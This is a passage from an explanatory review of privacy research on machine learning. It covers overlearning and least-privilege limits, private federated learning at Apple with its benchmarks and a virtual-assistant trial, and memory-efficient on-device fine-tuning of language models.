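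Deleting an embedding does not always remove it either, because some databases mark an entry as deleted but leave it in storage. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports partial reconstruction of text from such entries, so a company may still hold some of the content of documents it has deleted. Scrambling the embeddings with a secret rotation helped only until the attacker found the key in the server's configuration files.

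### Least privilege and data protection law

In a short 2018 essay, *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, Shmatikov and Song argued that nobody had a way to measure what a model had learned from its training data. Accuracy measures how well a model does its task but not what else it has learned. They blamed this extra learning on the large spare capacity of neural networks, which also makes it possible to deliberately encode data in a model. They called for a "principle of least privilege for machine learning", under which a model should capture only the information it needs for its task. The教principle is borrowed from computer security, where it means that a program should have only the access it needs.

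By the time of the overlearning paper, Song and Shmatikov were less hopeful about controlling what models learn. They argued that learning cannot be a regulated "purpose" of data collection under the GDPR. In their account, the law requires organizations to disclose every purpose and obtain consent, but no one can list everything a model has learned. Someone could also use the model for something new after its owner erased the original data. They concluded that regulators should focus on how people apply models, and accept that the models may still recognize sensitive attributes.

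The advice is sensible, but the argument about purpose goes too far. A purpose is what an organization intends to do with data, and "training a gender classifier" is a purpose it can state even if the model also learns other things. Consent is also just one of several legal grounds for using personal data under the GDPR. The experiments do show that a stated purpose does not technically limit what the finished model can do. If a company later uses its gender classifier to identify people, that is a new use of personal data, and regulators can address it directly.

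Whether least privilege is achievable at all is partly a mathematical question. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, gave the idea a precise definition. Anyone who uses a service has to reveal the answer to the task, so they count only leakage beyond that. Let Z be the representation and Y the true task label. Z satisfies the principle at level γ if, for every attribute S,

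(best accuracy at guessing S from Z and Y) / (best accuracy at guessing S from Y alone) ≤ 2^γ

They measure usefulness the same way, as the base-2 logarithm of how many times more accurately someone can predict Y from Z than by guessing. They proved that a representation with usefulness above γ cannot satisfy the principle at level γ. A representation that helps with its task must therefore reveal something else to at least the same degree, whatever method produced it.

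The proof assumes that labels are uncertain, meaning that every label has some chance of being correct for every input. This is reasonable for judgments on which people disagree, such as whether a person is smiling. The proof does not cover labels that are a fixed function of the input, such as whether a photo is wider than it is tall. In that case, a phone can compute the label and send nothing else. When labels are uncertain, even sending only the model's prediction of a smile reveals something about the photo beyond the label a person gave it.

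This makes the definition very strict, and the theorem is weaker support for "intrinsic" overlearning than it may appear. It guarantees that some attribute leaks, but not that anyone cares about that attribute. It is also compatible with the Places365 result, where censoring hid one chosen attribute. The guaranteed leak can also be small. The gender classifier from the overlearning paper was about 1.8 times as accurate as guessing, so if the theorem applies to it, some attribute must leak by at least that factor. Identity leaked by a factor of about 12 beyond anything the gender answer could reveal, and the theorem doesn't show that a gender classifier has to leak nearly that much.

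Stadler and colleagues criticize the earlier claim for relying on experiments with a single task and attribute. That is a little unfair, since Song and Shmatikov tested seven tasks, though with only one attribute for each. The newer experiments covered many combinations of 12 facial attributes. For every task, the model's leakage of at least one other attribute exceeded its usefulness for the task. When the researchers censored the attribute that leaked most, another still exceeded that level, an effect they compare to whack-a-mole. They also proved that a standard form of differential privacy, in which each person's device adds the noise, satisfies their least-privilege principle at the same level. Under their assumption about labels, least privilege therefore can't provide the less demanding alternative to differential privacy that some researchers had hoped for.

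Even perfect least privilege would not prevent every harmful inference, because the task's output can itself be revealing. In the face data, the label "attractive" was correlated with gender, so a service that returned only that label would still reveal something about gender. Stadler and colleagues suggest that providers test whether outputs reveal the attributes people consider most sensitive, and tell users the results. Providers could use the attack models from Song's papers to test representations in the same way, though only for attributes they think to check.

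## Private federated learning and on-device training at Apple

Differential privacy needs thousands of participants. The 2018 experiments on shared updates had too few, but Apple has enough phones to provide them. Most of Song's papers at Apple are about making private federated learning work without losing too much accuracy, and a 2025 paper is about how much training a single phone can do.

### One round of training

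At the start of a round, a server sends the current parameters θ to a random sample of devices, called a cohort. Four steps follow:

1. Each device trains the model on its own data and calculates how far the parameters moved. This difference is its update.
2. If the overall size of the update exceeds a limit S, the device scales it down to S. This is called clipping.
3. A secure aggregation system adds up the clipped updates without revealing any single one.
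4. Random noise goes into the sum, and the server uses the noisy average to adjust the shared model.

With m devices, updates Δᵢ and step size η, the new parameters are

θ_new = θ + (η/m) · (Σᵢ Δᵢ · min(1, S/‖Δᵢ‖) + noise)

*pfl-research* (Granqvist, Song and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two leaks. Someone at the server could inspect one device's update, and someone with the finished model could extract information about its training data. Secure summing hides individual updates, while the noise limits what the sum and the finished model reveal. Clipping hides little by itself, but it caps each person's influence, so the designers know how much noise will mask that influence. *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Song and colleagues, 2022) cites three of Song's Cornell papers to explain why federated learning needs the noise.

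Secure summing does not reduce accuracy, because the total is the same. Clipping discards part of the largest updates. The noise usually reduces accuracy the most, by an amount that depends on the size of the cohort and of the model. Averaging over ten times as many devices cuts a given amount of noise to a tenth. But every parameter gets its own noise, while the limit S applies to the whole update, so a model with 100 times as many parameters has ten times as much noise relative to the largest permitted update.

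### Measuring the cost of privacy

Researchers often test federated learning on standard image collections that they have split among simulated users. *FLAIR* (Song, Granqvist and Talwar, 2022) introduced a more realistic dataset of 429,078 images, grouped by the 51,414 Flickr users who posted them. Software removed photos with faces, and annotators removed others that could identify someone. The annotators then labeled the objects in each photo, using 17 broad classes and 1,628 narrow ones. The data is uneven, as one would expect from real users. The most active 2.3% of users have as many images as everyone else combined, and 87% of users have a photo labeled "structure" but only 1.4% have one labeled "religion". In a post introducing the dataset, Apple argued that private machine learning needed shared benchmarks like those that had helped the rest of the field.

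The researchers started with a network already trained on public images and trained three versions of it, one with all the data in one place, one with federated learning, and one with private federated learning at ε = 2. The scores below are average precision, which measures how well a model ranks images containing an object above images without it (100 is perfect).

| Classes | Central | Federated | Private federated |
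|---|---|---|---|
| 17 broad classes, average | 67.7 | 62.1 | 44.3 |
| Outdoor (common) | 96.3 | 95.6 | 89.6 |
| Fire (uncommon) | 70.3 | 61.1 | 18.6 |
| Games (rare) | 42.4 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| 1,628 narrow classes, average | 20.3 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Few users have photos of games, so their contribution to the average is small, and the noise added for privacy obscures it. Differential privacy hides unusual data, which also makes that data hard for a model to learn. Unusual data can also be the most revealing. In Song and Shmatikov's audits, rare words did the most to show whose text a model had been trained on.

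The loss varies, however. On the same images, Granqvist and colleagues later reported an average of about 62 for the broad classes without privacy and 61.5 with it. The settings presumably differed. The 2022 tests simulated the noise of a 5,000-person cohort with only about 41,000 people to train on, and the loss from privacy is much smaller when each cohort is a tiny fraction of the population.

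These later results come from pfl-research, Apple's free software for simulating private federated learning. Training on real phones is too slow to try hundreds of settings. The software runs the devices' training, the clipping and the noise, but leaves out the network traffic. This makes it fast, but it can't be used to measure how long training on real phones would take. On a small image test with one graphics processor, it finished in 4.2 minutes, while five alternatives took between 29 minutes and five hours. On FLAIR it took 1.8 hours, compared with 18 and 30.5 hours for the two alternatives tested. The developers ran these comparisons themselves, but the gaps are too wide to be explained by small differences in setup.

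Simulation speed matters because private training needs large cohorts, which few researchers simulate. Granqvist and colleagues found that of 162 recent conference papers with federated learning simulations, 142 gave results for 100 devices or fewer and only six went beyond 1,000. In their own tests, SCAFFOLD, a popular method that corrects for differences between users' data, did no better than plain averaging on any benchmark, although they had tuned some shared settings for plain averaging.

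### Language models

A language model needs a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces from a fixed list. Developers normally build the list by counting words in the training data, but in federated learning they can't see that data. A list built from public text fits that data less well. For example, a tokenizer from before the pandemic would break "covid" into several pieces, giving the model more pieces to keep track of. Developers can count words privately, but this uses up some of the privacy budget, the total ε that the designers allow.

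Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a language model privately with a tokenizer built from Wikipedia, had the model generate text, and built a new tokenizer from that text. The generated text was barely coherent, but its word frequencies were close to those in the users' text. Generating the text and building the new tokenizer used no additional privacy budget, because differential privacy also covers anything computed from a private model without going back to the users' data.

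On Reddit comments, the new tokenizer lowered perplexity (lower is better) from 276.5 to 257.7. A tokenizer built directly from users' text, which would violate their privacy, gave 256.9. On posts from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, perplexity fell from 124.6 to 108.7, compared with 108.2 for the tokenizer built from users' text. The share of words predicted correctly rose only slightly, from 22.2% to 22.5% on Reddit and from 31.8% to 32.4% on Stack Overflow. For these results, the researchers trained a model from scratch with the new tokenizer. Switching tokenizers during training also worked if it was timed well. Switching after 1,000 of 5,000 rounds was too early, because the model had not yet learned the users' vocabulary well enough, and switching after 4,000 left it too little time to adjust.

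A large vocabulary causes a different problem, because each word's row of numbers adds to the update. With 100,000 words, the update came to 112 MB, and all of it needed noise. Xu, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Training Large-Vocabulary Neural Language Models by Private Federated Learning for Resource-Constrained Devices*, had the server pick a random subset of words in each round. Devices still train the whole model but send back only the rows for those words, scaled up to make the result correct on average. For the other layers the researchers used LoRA, which freezes a table of weights W and trains two thin tables, L and R, whose product is added to it:

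W′ = W + L · R

Together the two methods cut the update to 4.8 MB. The researchers then trained a speech recognition model on users' devices, starting from one trained on only a small set of assistant queries. Perplexity fell from 71.8 to 67.5, close to the 67.3 of a model trained centrally without privacy protections. Speech recognition improved less, with the share of misrecognized words falling from 4.29% to 4.12%, about halfway to the central model's 3.97%.

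Training from scratch went worse. On Stack Overflow, the best private model had a perplexity of 64.8, compared with 51.0 for ordinary training, and adding LoRA raised it to between 77 and 78. On FLAIR, a pretrained network also did much better under private training than one trained from scratch. Private federated learning seems better suited to adapting an existing model than to training a new one.

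dblp also lists two manuscripts on private federated learning that Song wrote with Mona Chitnis and others. One, from 2023, concerns language models, and the other, from 2024, concerns training in which devices do not all report at the same time.

### Adding up updates without a trusted server

In *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023), Talwar, Jina and colleagues designed a way to do the summing without trusting any single server. Song is one of the paper's 37 authors.

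Each device splits every number x in its update into two shares. It picks a random number r, sends r to one server and sends x − r to the other. The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, so each share on its own looks random. Each server adds up its shares, and the two totals together give the sum of the updates. Each device also adds noise with variance σ²/B to its update before splitting it. If a cohort has at least B devices, the sum has noise with at least the intended variance σ², and the servers never hold the sum without noise.

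The design also hides who took part. Each device decides at random whether to join a round, and a chain of relays conceals where its message came from. Suppose one round gives its participants a guarantee of ε, and each person joins with probability q. For an observer who does not know who joined, the guarantee improves to

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

With ε = 1 and q = 0.02, ε′ is about 0.034. Over 2,500 rounds, the researchers calculate a total ε of 0.8, compared with more than 100 without this protection. The figure of more than 100 exaggerates the benefit because it is calculated as if every person took part in every round. Their more careful analysis gives 8.3. Compared with that figure, the protection still reduces the most that one person's data can multiply the probability of a result from about 4,000 to 2.2. Accuracy stays the same because the model still learns from the same number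 of people.

A dishonest server could try to expose one person's update by filling the rest of the cohort with fake updates it already knows. Anonymous tokens make this difficult by limiting each device to one contribution. Devices also prove that their updates are within the permitted size without revealing them. This limits how far a few malicious users can distort the model.

Users still have to trust that the two servers do not share what they receive. Talwar and colleagues allow one organization to run both, though they say separate organizations would be safer. Most of the protection also depends on software in the device's operating system, so someone worried about Apple itself would have to rely on outsiders inspecting that software. The paper describes a design but does not report deploying it.

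Each device adds its own noise, so the design also rules out some better methods, such as coordinating noise across rounds. In the pfl-research tests, coordinated noise lowered perplexity on Stack Overflow from 69.1 to 62.5. Talwar and colleagues leave this limitation to future work.

### A trial in Apple's virtual assistant

In *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*, Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) used the method to train a model that chooses apps for Apple's virtual assistant. When someone asks for music without naming an app, the model either opens the most likely app or prompts the user to choose. Song is the third of the paper's ten authors.

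The team first ran simulations with pfl-research at ε = 2. A model trained centrally without privacy made the same choice as the user 85.6% of the time. The private version reached 85.2% with 10,000 devices per round, but only 83% with 1,000. The team then trained on real phones, using choices that people had made in the assistant. The share of requests for which the model directly opened the right app rose from 89.18% to 89.86%.

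In a two-week trial on about 15 million devices, the assistant asked users to choose between apps 15.6% less often, and the rate of completed tasks rose by 0.07%. Since completed tasks did not fall, the model was probably not just guessing more. The old model had learned from older data collected on servers, and Ji and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to changes in people's habits since then, so the gain does not show that private training beats central training. Private federated learning let Apple update the model without collecting new data from individuals, which is arguably the more useful result.

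The account gives no ε for the training on real phones and no margin of error for the trial, and it has a placeholder where the number of eligible devices should be.

It gives more detail on practical difficulties. Simulations mislead if server data is produced differently from phone data, so the team recommends generating both in the same way. Developers also can't look at the data on phones to check that there is enough, so they have to run a separate private count first. Training was sensitive to its settings and broke down when devices made more than three passes over their data or the server took steps that were too large. Adjusting only the top layer of an existing model worked better than retraining all of it, and also required sending less data and adding less noise.

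### Fine-tuning a language model on one phone

All of this requires training on the phone, which is hard with large language models. The usual method, backpropagation, runs an example through the model, measures the error, and works backwards layer by layer to find how each parameter should change. Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer, so it takes far more memory than running the model. Phones give little memory to background tasks.

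MeZO avoids this problem by training without backpropagation. It nudges the parameters in a random direction, runs the model twice, and uses the difference in error to determine which way to move them. This takes little memory, but a random direction is rarely a good one, so training needs many more steps.

Song and Tang (2025), in *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*, made backpropagation itself fit. Their method, MeBP, trains only LoRA tables and saves memory in three ways:

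- **Compressed weights.** The frozen weights stay in the phone's storage at 4 bits each. The program loads and decompresses those for one block of the model at a time, just before using them.
- **Checkpoints in storage.** On the way forward, the program saves only the results passed from one block to the next, and it keeps these in storage too.
- **Recomputation.** On the way back, it reloads a block's saved input, recomputes everything inside that block, works out the changes to its LoRA tables, and deletes the checkpoint.

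This works because backpropagation is local. If a block turns x into y, and E is the final error, then

∂E/∂x = (∂E/∂y) · (∂y/∂x)

The block needs only its input, its weights, and the gradient ∂E/∂y from the next block. Peak memory therefore depends mainly on the block that uses the most memory, not on the whole model.

On an iPhone 15 Pro Max, with texts of 256 tokens, the results were:

| Model | MeZO, seconds per step | MeBP, seconds per step | MeZO, peak MB | MeBP, peak MB |
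|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.68 | 3.85 | 319 | 320 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.47 | 9.09 | 452 | 460 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.28 | 17.96 | 554 | 662 |
| Gemma3 1B | 4.88 | 9.48 | 564 | 569 |
| Gemma3 4B | 16.86 | 28.58 | 962 | 1,029 |

Each MeBP step takes longer than a MeZO step but improves the model much more. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, 100 MeBP steps take about 15 minutes and improve the model substantially, while 1,000 MeZO steps take about 91 minutes and improve it only slightly. Even after 100,000 MeZO steps, which would take more than six days at this speed, the model was worse than after 1,000 steps of backpropagation.

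Song and Tang say that all the models train in less than 1 GB, but the peak they list for the largest is 1,029 MB. With texts as long as 1,024 tokens, a training step for the 1.5B model takes 34 seconds and uses 994 MB, so they suggest using the method for messages and short emails.

In October 2026, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann of Saarland University noted in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* that Song and Tang had timed only individual steps on the phone and had tested training quality on a server. The Saarland researchers trained a 3B model to completion on an iPhone 17 Pro. With one user's history of 405 product reviews, training took 1.74 hours and 47% of a battery charge. The phone slowed to about half its initial speed as it heated up, with half of the slowdown occurring in roughly the first six minutes. Pausing to let it cool made the whole job take longer. With 987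 reviews, a full battery ran out a little over halfway through training.

This test used different software from MeBP and about 4 GB of memory, and the app had to stay open with the screen on. But heat would probably slow MeBP too, so the 15 minutes above could be closer to half an hour. MeZO would have no advantage here, since it keeps the phone busy for much longer.

In the Saarland test of predicting how users tag movies, training on the phone raised accuracy from 36.6% to 48.6%, nearly matching the 48.8% reached by training on a server. Most users had short histories, and the median user's training took three minutes. But the users who gained most had long histories, and training on those takes the most resources. On the other six tasks, which were tested only on a server, personal training helped little or not at all.

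Geyko and colleagues also found that part of the slowness came from a software problem in MLX, Apple's machine learning framework. Its fast routine for the backward pass was faulty and unused. Their repair, now part of MLX, made training 1.47 times as fast and cut its energy use by a third. They also mention a newer method, MeSP, that halves MeBP's memory use, though its developers again measured only single steps.
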